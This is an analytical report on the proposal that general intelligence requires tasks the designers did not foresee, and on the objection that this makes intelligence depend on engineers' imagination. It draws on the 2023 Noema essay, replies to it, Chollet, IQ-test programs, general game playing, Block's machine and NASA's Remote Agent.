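# Defining general intelligence by tasks its designers did not foresee

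## The definition and the objection to it

Computer scientists use "general intelligence" to mean competence across many kinds of tasks. A task is a kind of problem with some way of scoring the answers, such as translating a paragraph or winning a game of chess. Most artificial intelligence programs are narrow systems, competent at one task or a fixed set of them. MYCIN, which Ted Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. SYSTRAN only translated text, and IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine without this limit, and researchers have never agreed on how to tell when they have one.

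One common proposal is that a system is generally intelligent only if it can do tasks that its designers, the people who build and train it, did not envision. Critics object that this makes a system's intelligence depend on what its designers happened to imagine. This report calls these the unforeseen-tasks definition and the foresight objection. Both appear clearly in an exchange that began in 2023.

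### The argument in Noema

In the autumn of that year, the magazine *Noema* published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The article discussed large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, which learn their behaviour from a huge amount of example text called training data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that these models already had the most important parts of AGI.

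"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" readily acknowledges that the language models of 2023 invented scholarly citations and court cases, repeated the biases of their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. It compares them to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. Later machines were far better in speed, memory and reliability, but ENIAC counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run sequential, looping and conditional instructions, which the earlier Differential Analyzer could not. The essay likewise claims generality for language models, not quality.

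They found generality of five kinds:

- Topics: the training text, hundreds of gigabytes of it, covers whatever people have written about online.
- Tasks: one and the same model answers questions, writes stories, summarizes, translates, transcribes speech, and calls on other software to take actions.
- Modalities: the popular models handle images as well as text, some also process audio and video, and a few connect to robotic sensors and actuators.
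- Languages: large models converse in dozens of languages and translate between them, even for pairs with no example translations in the training data.
- Instructability: a user can set the model a new task in the prompt, which is the text the user gives it.

Instructability carries most of the weight in what follows. In ordinary machine learning, engineers adjust a model's internal numbers until it does well on the training examples. In-context learning leaves those numbers alone: the model takes on a new task from the prompt itself. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, researchers speak of few-shot learning. If it contains only a description of the task, they speak of zero-shot learning. The authors gave two zero-shot examples. One was a request for a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway. The other introduced a word that they seem to have made up, "equiantonyms", meaning pairs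 of opposites with the same number of letters, and asked the model for some. (*Love* and *hate* would do.)

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but they also saw a real break between narrow and general intelligence. A narrow system does one task or a predetermined set, and its engineers train it explicitly for each. Training one model on several tasks together, known as multitask learning, does not make it general, because such models "still operate within the confines of tasks envisioned by the engineers." Much of the labour in building narrow systems goes into collecting and labelling a dataset for each task, so the tasks are largely settled before the system exists. A general model "can perform tasks the designers never envisioned." They argued that in-context learning makes this possible by widening the range of tasks from anything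 in the training data to anything a person can describe.

The claim about range covered "pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that can be posed and answered in natural language, and for which performance can be quantified. This range is broad, but it excludes driving a car.

The essay's later claim that general intelligence is continuous fits a little awkwardly with this dividing line. The claim draws on work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on misleading metrics. A test made up only of five-digit arithmetic makes the skill seem to arrive suddenly as models grow, but the same skill improves gradually when the test includes shorter numbers and gives partial credit. This is compatible with a break between narrow and general intelligence if skill varies smoothly but confinement to a fixed list of tasks does not. The essay does not spell that out, and if that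 is what was meant, the distinction depends heavily on the clause about designers.

They also rejected what they called prescriptive criticism, the demand that a system have the right sort of construction as well as pass a test. They wrote that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. But what the engineers envisioned is a fact about a system's history, which a test score can't reveal unless the testers also know what the engineers had in mind.

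The wording of the condition also changes, and the versions are not equivalent. At the start of the essay, the models cope with novel tasks "they were not trained for". In the central passage, the tasks are ones the designers never envisioned. Later, where the authors distinguish a language model from a mere tool such as a screwdriver, its skills go beyond what "its programmers or users" imagined, which includes many more people. An engineer can foresee a task and still not train a model for it. Anyone who built a language model might have guessed that somebody would ask for a cat poem in the style of Hemingway, though presumably nobody assembled a dataset of such poems. "Equiantonyms" come closer to a task that nobody had thought of.

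### The reply on Jina AI's blog

A post on the company blog of Jina AI, which sells AI models, states the foresight objection explicitly. The post ends by inviting readers to get in touch about their business processes. It is relevant here for the objection but has no standing as scholarship. The writer had studied AI at Stanford under Daphne Koller, from a first edition of Norvig's own textbook. Scott Martens, who signed other opinion pieces on the blog, is a plausible but unconfirmed candidate for the writer. His *Dancing Bears on Cocaine* (2023) makes a similar case that people mistake fluent language for intelligence, and his *When AI Makes AI* (2024), like the reply to Noema, partly blames science fiction for overheated talk about AI. The date is also uncertain, but late 2023 is a reasonable guess because the writer calls the Noema essay recent.

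The writer found Agüera y Arcas and Norvig unclear about what general intelligence is, even though they have a section on that question. The writer summarized their view as saying that general intelligences can do more than one kind of thing, can do things their designers did not specifically intend, and can do things a user specifies in instructions without anyone having programmed them in. The writer added that this might be a misunderstanding. The summary is mostly fair, but "did not specifically intend" is a weaker condition than "never envisioned", because people foresee many things they do not intend.

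After quoting the passage about multitask learning, the writer objects that this approach defines artificial general intelligence "to exist only when engineers have poor imaginations." The argument ends with the next sentence, "That doesn't seem quite right." The writer presumably means that, of two identical machines, the one with the less imaginative builders would count as more intelligent, which is absurd if intelligence is a property of the machine. The writer doesn't defend that inference or discuss whether someone who holds the Noema definition must accept it.

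The objection comes with two further complaints. First, zero-shot examples may not be unforeseen, since a model that picks out zebras from the description "a horse with stripes" has already been trained on horses, on stripes and on matching words to images. Second, ChatGPT may be doing only the one task its engineers gave it, which is to add the next word to a text.

The writer also pointed out that computers have long produced correct results that surprised people, citing a planning program aboard a NASA space probe that in 1999 did something right that its engineers could not have had in mind. The writer complained that the Noema article gave no examples of performance beyond what engineers envisioned. This is a little harsh, because the article included the Hemingway poem and the equiantonyms. But it presented them as illustrations of zero-shot learning and left the reader to connect them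 with the claim about designers.

According to the Jina AI post, AGI suffers more from a lack of definitions than from poor metrics, and the goalposts move as a result. The usual complaint in AI is that the goalposts recede, because once researchers solve a problem, people decide that it never needed intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described this pattern in her history of the field, and a quip attributed to Larry Tesler is that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". The post described Agüera y Arcas and Norvig as having done something more novel by moving the goalposts to a place the field had already passed. The writer thought this would make the label "general intelligence" meaningless and would satisfy nobody who was still waiting for HAL 9000.

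### Marcus's complaint

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting" within about a week of its publication. He made the charge in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The description of an October 23 podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), contained much the same accusation.

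Marcus was applying criteria he had drawn up the year before, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term AGI. One criterion was reliability, which the models of 2023 lacked. They could not dependably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained all of these. Marcus and Davis asked Legg whether he accepted the Noema argument, and they took his diplomatic answer as agreement that it had lowered the standard. They rejected outright the claim that language models were competent at nearly any information task, and gave cross-examining a hostile witness and reading a full-length book as counterexamples. They gave little weight to good benchmark scores because outsiders could not know how many law exams were in GPT-4's training data. They also objected to the claim that the most important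 parts of AGI were already in place, because nobody can know which parts are most important until someone has built the whole.

This dispute is about how demanding the definition should be, and it is independent of the foresight objection. A defender of the unforeseen-tasks definition could answer Marcus by adding a reliability requirement, but would still have to explain why the definition should depend on what the designers foresaw.

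One of his arguments bears directly on unforeseen tasks. Things often turn out to be useful for purposes other than the original one. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop. Neither is generally intelligent. These are good examples against the view that unplanned usefulness is enough for general intelligence. They are weaker against the Noema position as a whole, because people had to write new software before a graphics chip could do anything new, whereas a language model takes on a new task when somebody describes it. They also do not contradict the bare definition, which requires the ability to do unforeseen tasks but does not make that ability sufficient.

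### What Agüera y Arcas wrote later

Neither of the *Noema* authors seems to have answered these replies directly. Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject in *Noema* in 2025 with his Google colleague James Manyika, but their essay, *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, mentions neither Marcus nor the Jina AI post. They reversed the charge of moving the goalposts, writing that AGI "may already be here" and that "we just keep shifting the goalposts." They suspected that an AI researcher from 2002, given an hour with a current model, would have called it AGI without hesitation. People used to compare a model with anyone at all, but now compare it with the best human expert in each field. On breadth alone, the two judged individual humans to be less general than the models. They also described cars and humanoid robots controlled by systems built along the lines of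 language models, whereas in 2023 Marcus could write that robotics made little or no use of the underlying architecture.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika left out the clause about designers and instead credited much of the generality to unsupervised training, which they described as machine learning "without stipulating a task." Engineers train the model to predict text, sound or images in a generic way, and it can then take instructions for any task, "even an entirely novel one", if somebody describes the task or shows an example, or if the model can infer it. The Jina AI writer had called this same procedure a single task. The two sides evidently could not settle whether next-word prediction counts as one task or none by examining the training more closely.

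The 2025 essay mentions designers' expectations only as personal recollection. Its two authors recall that most of the people involved in early language models, themselves included, expected real AI to need a special algorithm that nobody had yet discovered, and were shocked that next-word prediction at a massive scale was enough. By their account, then, the generality of these systems surprised some of the people who built them, but the essay does not make that surprise part of what general intelligence is.

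Others have since reached the 2023 conclusion. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on a *Nature* commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who hold that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist by reasonable standards.

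## The case for requiring tasks the designers did not foresee

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said little in defence of their clause about designers. The best argument for it is older than their essay and is about who deserves credit when a program succeeds. Suppose a programmer works out how to solve a certain kind of puzzle and writes the method down as code. The program can then solve such puzzles, but the programmer did the part that took intelligence. If the program also solves a kind of puzzle the programmer never thought about, the programmer can't have worked out a method for it in advance, so the solution seems to be the program's own work. Anyone who wants general intelligence to be a property of the machine therefore has reason to look for it in tasks the designers did not foresee.

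François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, used this idea to answer the complaint that critics of AI keep moving the goalposts. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, observers can safely infer a general ability to learn new skills. A chess program may have reached the same strength without that ability, so the same inference isn't safe. Chollet argues that people credit the program with the intelligence of the researchers who created it. If he is right, the critics who refused to call each new program intelligent were not being unfair, because the intelligence they had seen belonged to the researchers.

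He concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. The same work develops this idea into a formal measure. The argument about credit requires only the less radical claim that the designers did the thinking in some clear cases.

### Programs that pass intelligence tests

Psychologists designed intelligence tests to measure general ability in people, so a program that passes one looks like a good candidate for general intelligence. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy questions of the kind found in such tests, such as "Figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Bringsjord and Schimanski's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* describes it as the largest program written up to that time in Lisp, the main programming language of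 early AI.

Chollet gives ANALOGY no credit for its answers. Anyone who builds a test-taking program can look at the questions beforehand, solve them in the abstract, and write the solution into the program, and he thinks Evans did this. On this account, Evans worked out a general method for such questions, without needing to store an answer to each, and the program applied it to the figures it received, so the answers show his ability and not the program's. Bringsjord and Schimanski instead proposed defining AI as the building of systems that score well on intelligence tests, though they allowed that readers might find this "preposterously narrow".

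A much smaller program makes a better example, because Sanghi and Dowe published both its method and its scores. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which is about 960 lines of Perl. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012).

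Sanghi and Dowe found that the same few types of question kept coming up in the intelligence tests they examined, and they wrote a program with rules for some of those types. The program first searches a question for keywords. "What" together with "series", for instance, marks a sequence to continue. It then checks the sequence against patterns they knew were common, including arithmetic progressions (7, 10, 13, 16), geometric progressions (3, 6, 12, 24), Fibonacci sequences, and hybrids such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, in which each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. For questions that ask for letters that finish one word and begin the next, the program tries candidates from a list of 25,143 words. The two papers give conflicting accounts of whether it could also fill a gap in the middle of a sequence.

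The program also had human help during the test. Someone retyped most of the questions for it, so a puzzle printed as "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". The missing letters could be *re*, for *wire* and *rent*. For picture questions, which it could not process, it received the average score of a random guess.

On twelve tests the program averaged 96.27, where the average person scores about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 108 on another, but only 59, 60 and 84 on the remaining three. The average therefore depends heavily on Eysenck's style of question, and it falls to about 83 if his eight tests are counted as one. The program did well where a test relied on mathematics and pattern recognition, and badly where it relied on general knowledge and language. Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail any test that strayed from the usual types, because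 it would not be able to identify the questions, which a person could usually do.

This is close to an ideal case for the argument about credit. Two people noticed that test-setters are fond of Fibonacci sequences, so they coded the sequence into the program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explained that the exercise was meant to show that conventional IQ tests are unsuitable for machines, and that nobody was claiming the program was intelligent.

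Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were answering the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to submit their programs to a specially made battery of intelligence tests. Programmers would see the types of test in advance at the lower level of the challenge but not at the higher, and only a computer that passed the higher level "could be said to be truly intelligent". Detterman evidently shared the intuition behind the unforeseen-tasks definition. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conceded that the Perl program perhaps qualified only for the lower level, but they pointed out that it had passed tests it had not been given before. Both can be true, because a new test may consist entirely of question types that the programmers had foreseen.

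### General game playing

Games let researchers vary more than the individual question. Deep Blue's programmers had done most of the interesting analysis of chess before any match began. In *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, Pell (1993) proposed programs that would take in the rules of unknown games and play them without human assistance. Strong play would be evidence that the program had analysed each game "instead of its human designer". In a related paper, *METAGAME*, he complained that people did most of the analysis even in projects that used machine learning, which made it hard to judge how general any method was. His remedy was a publicly available generator that would produce new games within a class specified in advance.

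An annual competition on similar lines has run since 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) tells its history. Genesereth started the competition, and Björnsson co-wrote the program that had won it three times. At the start of a match, a central program sends each player its role, the rules in a formal language, and two time limits, one for studying the rules and one for each move. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines to describe, and chess may take several hundred. The organisers choose the games and like to adapt familiar ones, for example checkers on a cylindrical board, or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

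A chess programmer can build in a formula for judging positions, perhaps by adding up the value of the pieces. An entrant in the general game playing competition can't do that, because the entrant doesn't know beforehand what the pieces will be or whether there will be any. Genesereth and Björnsson concluded that skill at general game playing depends on the player's intelligence rather than the programmer's.

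The early entries relied on rules of thumb meant to suit many games, such as keeping one's own options open and restricting the opponent's. Cluneplayer, the first winner, played practice games during the study period to set the weight of each rule. This backfired in the final of the second competition, which was a variant of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent, and the best way it found to do so was to give away its own pieces. Björnsson's program, CadiaPlayer, instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position to the end and uses the results to estimate how good each move is. This worked much better, and almost every later entry adopted some version of it. A human player won the first demonstration match against the competition's winner, but by 2013 the programs had won every one since.

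Genesereth later asked a journalist, in IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, whether the intelligence is in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it. For Deep Blue, the answer is fairly clearly the programmer. For CadiaPlayer, it is less clear than the founders' rhetoric suggests. Its designers did not analyse tic-tac-toe on nine boards, but they did choose a search method they had reason to expect would work across many games. A sceptic can say that humans still supplied the recipe, and that it is only a more general one, for finding a decent move in any game of this sort rather than for playing chess. A defender should probably accept that and reply that every system, including a person, has to start with something. Credit would then be a matter of degree, and CadiaPlayer would deserve more of it than Deep Blue.

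The programmers also knew a good deal about the games in advance. The games were finite, every player had full information about the state of the game, and the rules were always written in the same language. Genesereth and Björnsson listed several ways to take some of this knowledge away. Players might lack part of the information, as in Battleship, or might see only examples of play and have to work out the rules. In the most extreme version, which the two did not expect anyone to work on soon, a player would receive a description of its sensors and effectors and a meter showing how well it was doing, and nothing else about the world. It is harder to credit programmers for a player's success when they knew less in advance about what it would face.

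The unforeseen-tasks definition does not treat success at such tasks as sufficient for general intelligence. A program that plays hundreds of games its designers never imagined might be unable to do anything else, but it would not be a counterexample to the definition.

### Block's machine

Sanghi and Dowe mostly built in methods. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block had already considered the extreme case, a machine whose programmers build in every answer. Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that a conversation of fixed length has a finite number of sensible opening sentences, a finite number of sensible responses to each, and so on until it ends. The programmers write out this whole tree and choose one good reply for every point at which the machine has to speak. The machine then only looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply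 stored there.

The machine is built so that it talks as sensibly as an intelligent person for as long as the conversation lasts. But calling it intelligent seems wrong, because any wit or good sense in its replies came from the people who chose them.

Block used the case to defend what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. If so, no test of behaviour alone can define intelligence, however long or varied it is.

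An obvious reply is that the machine could not physically exist. Suppose the other speaker has only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, which is surely too few. After thirty turns there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no one could write or store such a table.

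Psychologism is a doctrine about what could be the case, and a behavioural definition of intelligence has to classify Block's machine as intelligent or not, even if nobody can ever build it. The size of the table does not change that classification. The arithmetic is more useful to engineers, because it implies that any real machine that sustains a long, open conversation is not reading from a complete list of answers and must produce many of its replies by a method that needs less storage. This is a good argument for the unforeseen-tasks definition, since designers can prepare for only so much, and competence that extends far beyond their preparations has to come from somewhere else.

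But Block's machine fits the definition less well than it first seems to. If the same table had come about by accident, with no programmers, there would be nobody to credit for the machine's replies, yet it would be no more intelligent than before. The way it produces its replies disqualifies it. Psychologism is also hard to reconcile with the view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought that passing a good test should be enough.

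### The clause in earlier definitions

People have wanted machines that can manage without detailed instructions for about as long as AI has existed. In 1958 Friedberg, whom Chollet quotes, wrote that people must either reduce activities such as translation to an exact science or "develop a machine that can do things without being told precisely how". In the same year John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed an "advice taker". According to IEEE Spectrum, it would adapt its behaviour to statements about its surroundings and goals, without a programmer specifying each step. Edward Feigenbaum later described a spectrum of ways to instruct a computer, from spelling out every step, which leaves the user to supply the intelligence, to saying only what the user wants. All three were concerned with how much people have to tell a machine, not with what its designers had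 imagined.

Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition is less demanding. It describes AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and ANALOGY clearly qualifies. Chollet contrasts this with a definition that Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from McCarthy, on which AI is about making machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". This definition resembles the *Noema* clause, but its two conditions concern the machine's history rather than what its designers foresaw. The paraphrase is also weak evidence of McCarthy's own view, since Chollet notes that McCarthy thought the key to generality was better knowledge bases, which require a lot of preparation.

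In the AGI literature, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defined general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything. The definition doesn't mention designers, but Voss did make the argument about credit. People usually select and format the data before a learning system receives it, and he observed that "this additional intelligence resides in the human, not the software". This extends the argument from code to data, which matters for systems that learn most of what they can do. Voss also wanted machines that adapt to "new and unforeseen situations", but he didn't specify whether the situations had to be unforeseen by the designers or by someone else.

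In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel counted the ability to generalize to "fundamentally new areas" as part of AGI, but they too did not say to whom the areas should be new. They added that defining AGI precisely was part of the field's work. Researchers were still working on a definition when Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed approaches to defining AGI that drew on mathematics, engineering and biology.

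In 2019, Chollet described a level of ability called broad generalization, at which a system handles a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations that "could not have been foreseen by the creators of the system". This comes closest to the *Noema* wording, but it differs in two ways. First, "could not have been foreseen" is a harder condition to meet than "never envisioned", and it does not depend on how much thought the creators gave the matter. Second, Chollet reserved the name "general intelligence" for a higher level, at which a system can take on entirely new tasks across an unknown range of domains. Of these formulations, only the one in *Noema* defines general intelligence by what the designers actually had in mind.

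### Built-in answers and imagined tasks

The intelligence-test programs and Block's machine support the claim that a system's success at a task is little evidence of general intelligence if its designers built in the solution, either as a stored reply or as a method. The unforeseen-tasks definition goes further by excluding any task the designers imagined, even if they did nothing to prepare the system for it.

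The paper by Sanghi and Dowe contains a good test of the stronger claim. They listed nine common types of question and wrote code for only a few, but they thought about the others in some detail. In one sample question, Joe walks three blocks east, turns right and walks four more, and the task is to find how far he is from where he started. They explained how a program could use compass bearings and Pythagoras's theorem to get the answer, five blocks, but they didn't include this method in their own program. If their program had answered the question anyway, they would have been astonished, and it would be very odd to deny it credit because they had already thought about the question.

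The same goes for game playing. An entrant might correctly guess that the organisers will choose checkers on a cylinder, but if the entrant writes no code with that game in mind, the guess doesn't affect how the program plays.

Designers can also build in the answer to a task they did not foresee. Sanghi and Dowe's routine for arithmetic progressions would also extend a timetable on which a bus leaves every twelve minutes, though they may well never have thought about buses. This problem is much greater with language models, because their training data can include worked solutions to a task that none of their engineers has considered. No engineer has read more than a tiny part of the text.

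A defender of the stronger claim still has a practical argument. Outsiders usually can't inspect a system well enough to tell what its designers built in, and designers who expect a task tend to prepare for it, sometimes unintentionally, through the data they collect or the version of the system they keep. A cautious examiner might therefore exclude every task the designers foresaw, losing some fair ones, to remove those they had prepared for. This is a sensible way to choose test questions, and hidden tests rely on much the same reasoning. But it treats the designers' foresight as evidence that an answer may have been built in, and that evidence can be misleading in a particular case, as it would be for Joe's walk.

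## Does the definition make intelligence depend on the engineers?

The Jina AI writer spent two sentences on the foresight objection and left out most of the reasoning, which an example can help fill in. Suppose two teams, A and B, each train a language model using the same published code, training text and settings, including the random numbers that start the process. The finished models are byte-identical, meaning every number stored in one matches the number in the same place in the other. An examiner gives both models the same fifty tasks, and both do them all well. The only difference is that before training began, someone on team A had listed those fifty tasks as things people might one day ask for, while nobody on team B had thought of any of them. The list did not affect anything team A did.

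Suppose also that the models can do these fifty tasks and no others, and that the fifty are varied enough to satisfy whatever else general intelligence requires. The objection then runs as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent only if it can do tasks that its designers did not envision. (This is the unforeseen-tasks definition.)
2. Two systems can be identical even though the designers of one envisioned tasks that the designers of the other did not.
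3. So, under the definition, one of two identical systems can be generally intelligent while the other is not.
4. But if two systems are identical, either both are generally intelligent or neither is.
5. So the definition is wrong.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender has to reject one of the assumptions. Designers who expect a task usually prepare for it, so someone might doubt that the two models could be identical. But the objection requires only that expecting a task sometimes has no effect on the model. This can happen in ordinary ways, for example when designers list the tasks they expect and then forget the list in a drawer.

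The example depends on the models being able to do only fifty tasks. If they could do a fifty-first that was missing from team A's list, A's model would meet the definition. Real language models can do far more tasks than anyone could list, for much the same reason that nobody could write out the table for Block's machine. A defender can therefore fairly say that no real team will ever disqualify its model by foreseeing everything it can do. This makes the objection less urgent in practice, but a definition of general intelligence should also classify the two models in the example correctly.

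Suppose that after the models go on sale, an engineer on team B thinks of all fifty tasks. If the definition treats every task the designers have envisioned so far as foreseen, B's model then stops being generally intelligent, although no copy of it has changed. A defender can prevent this by counting only what the designers thought of before training ended. This cutoff is sensible, because later thoughts can't affect the finished model. But team A's list didn't affect its model either, so the same reasoning supports ignoring the list.

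### Circular or extrinsic

The unforeseen-tasks definition can look circular, although the Jina AI writer did not call it that. A circular definition uses the term it is supposed to define, either directly or through other terms. "A generally intelligent system is one that has general intelligence" is directly circular. A dictionary that defines "clever" as "intelligent" and "intelligent" as "clever" is indirectly circular, and a reader who knows neither word can't learn either from it.

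The unforeseen-tasks definition isn't circular. It uses the words "system", "task", "designer" and "envision", which an investigator could apply without knowing what general intelligence is. The investigator could find out who built a model, ask them which tasks they had in mind, and compare their answers with what the model does. Only a fairly intelligent being can envision a task, but the investigator doesn't need a definition of intelligence to establish that an engineer considered a particular task, such as solving crosswords.

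It would be circular to define general intelligence as the ability to do unforeseen tasks and then explain that a model can do them because it is generally intelligent. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) warns against redescribing observed behaviour as a capacity and then treating that capacity as the cause of the behaviour. He compares this to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works because it contains a "dormitive principle". Such an explanation would be empty, but the definition could still be a good one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig avoid this mistake by explaining the ability by in-context learning.

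The foresight objection concerns a different fault, which can be explained using philosophers' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. A property is intrinsic if a thing has it purely because of what the thing itself is like, and extrinsic if it also depends on something else. A banknote's mass is intrinsic, but whether it is genuine is extrinsic, because even an atom-for-atom copy is a forgery if the central bank didn't print it. Perfect duplicates therefore share all their intrinsic properties but may differ in their extrinsic ones. A thing's extrinsic properties can also change when the thing itself doesn't. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, even if she is on another continent and hasn't heard the news.

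Under the unforeseen-tasks definition, general intelligence is extrinsic, meaning that it depends on facts outside the system. B's model loses it without itself changing, as a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies. This alone doesn't refute the definition, because "widow" and "genuine banknote" are perfectly good terms that also depend on outside facts. The objection also depends on the claim that general intelligence is intrinsic, which is why it includes the assumption that identical systems are alike in general intelligence.

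### Must identical machines be equally intelligent?

The best argument for this assumption is that people who ask whether a system is generally intelligent mostly want to know what it will be able to do, for instance whether they can give it a new kind of work. The models from teams A and B will do equally well at any work anyone gives them, so a customer choosing between the two learns nothing useful from the contents of team A's drawer.

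Bruiger would dispute that intelligence belongs to the machine alone. He asks whether it is "in the eye of the beholder" and argues that it is always someone's intelligence, "measured by someone with a particular yardstick for particular purposes." If he is right, general intelligence is not strictly intrinsic, since it depends on who is measuring and why. But any yardstick will give the same result for both models, whatever the purpose. The objection therefore requires only the weaker assumption that two identical systems are equally intelligent if they are in the same surroundings and the same people measure them in the same way. The designers' private thoughts can still differ under these conditions.

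Another of Bruiger's claims looks more useful to a defender. He holds that a tool has "only the derived intelligence of the agent designing or using it", and that an AI's intelligence belongs to its creators unless the AI is in effect an artificial organism. On this view a system's origin matters, as a banknote's does. But teams A and B made their models in exactly the same way, unlike the forger and the central bank, so they passed on the same amount of whatever intelligence creators can pass on to a machine. Even someone who judges machines by their origins therefore has no reason to treat the two models differently.

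It is especially hard for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig to deny that identical machines are equally intelligent. They opposed prescriptive criticism and thought that tests should decide the matter, and identical models pass the same tests. They also wanted to keep consciousness out of the definition of AGI because no account of it "would alter measured competence at any task". Team A's list doesn't alter measured competence at any task either, so by the same reasoning they should have left out the designers' foresight too.

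Since they were willing to amend an inadequate test, they might propose adding tasks that the designers hadn't thought of. But A's model and B's model would then need different tests. A correct answer to the same question would count in favour of one model and not the other, and examiners would have to find out what each model's engineers had foreseen before marking its answers.

### Minds that nobody designed

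People are the standard example of general intelligence, and on the usual scientific account nobody designed them; the human brain evolved through a process without foresight. If people have no designers, then no designer foresaw any of the tasks they can do, and everybody meets the condition automatically.

Every other living thing also meets the condition about designers. Bruiger points out that much animal behaviour that looks like reasoning or learning is inflexible reflex or instinct. No designer foresaw those reflexes, so a beetle meets the condition as easily as a mathematician does. A defender can still exclude the beetle for its lack of breadth, but then the clause about designers plays no part in excluding it. That clause can exclude only artefacts. If engineers listed everything a certain woman can do and then built an exact copy of her, the definition would count the woman as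 generally intelligent but not the copy.

Religious believers would get the opposite result. An omniscient creator would have foreseen every task anyone will ever do, so no human being would be generally intelligent under the definition. It would be very odd if people had to settle whether God exists before they could tell whether they were generally intelligent.

Chollet avoids the automatic pass by treating evolutionary history as something like the developer. He defines developer-aware generalization as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He writes that people have this ability because they can handle situations that earlier humans never experienced during their evolution. Driving on a motorway would count, but telling a friend's face from a stranger's presumably would not. This condition is much more informative because it excludes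 most of what a beetle does. Beetles mostly do what their ancestors did.

Chollet can do this because his definition is about what the developer has encountered. Evolution can't envision anything, but there are facts about which situations a species has met. Someone who keeps the *Noema* wording for machines and borrows Chollet's treatment of people would be holding machines to a standard based on imagination and people to one based on experience. Applying the standard of experience to both would be fairer, but it doesn't entirely settle the case of the two teams, because whoever wrote team A's list could perhaps be said to have encountered the tasks by thinking of them.

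### Surprising results from narrow systems

Systems that nobody would call generally intelligent often surprise their designers. One example is the NASA planner that the Jina AI writer mentions. The writer doesn't describe what the planner did in 1999, but the event was probably part of the test of Remote Agent, software that controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of one week that May. The engineers' account is less dramatic than the writer's.

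People on the ground normally send a spacecraft a detailed sequence of timed commands. Remote Agent received goals instead and worked out the commands on board. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that when the planner began its first plan on 17 May, its search followed a different path from the one they had seen in ground tests. This worried them, because conditions on the spacecraft were practically identical to those on the ground. The finished plan was correct, and they later traced the difference to a file of goals concerning asteroids, which the probe photographed to help it navigate. The file on the spacecraft didn't match the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem.

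The engineers had not expected that particular problem, but they had built the planner to solve problems of that sort. They had tested it on about 200 variations of its goals and starting conditions.

The writer may instead have been thinking of what the planner did when the probe's camera appeared to be stuck on. According to *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory where several of the engineers worked, Remote Agent made and carried out a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use. But the engineers had staged the failure, which was a "surprise challenge" from the operations team, according to the mission log reprinted as Space Daily's *Truckin' With Hal In Deep Space* (1999). The example therefore doesn't fit the definition, which requires a task the engineers did not foresee.

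The engineers' biggest surprise that week came on Tuesday morning, when they noticed that Remote Agent hadn't shut down the probe's ion engine as expected. Nayak and colleagues explain that two parts of the program had each started waiting for the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

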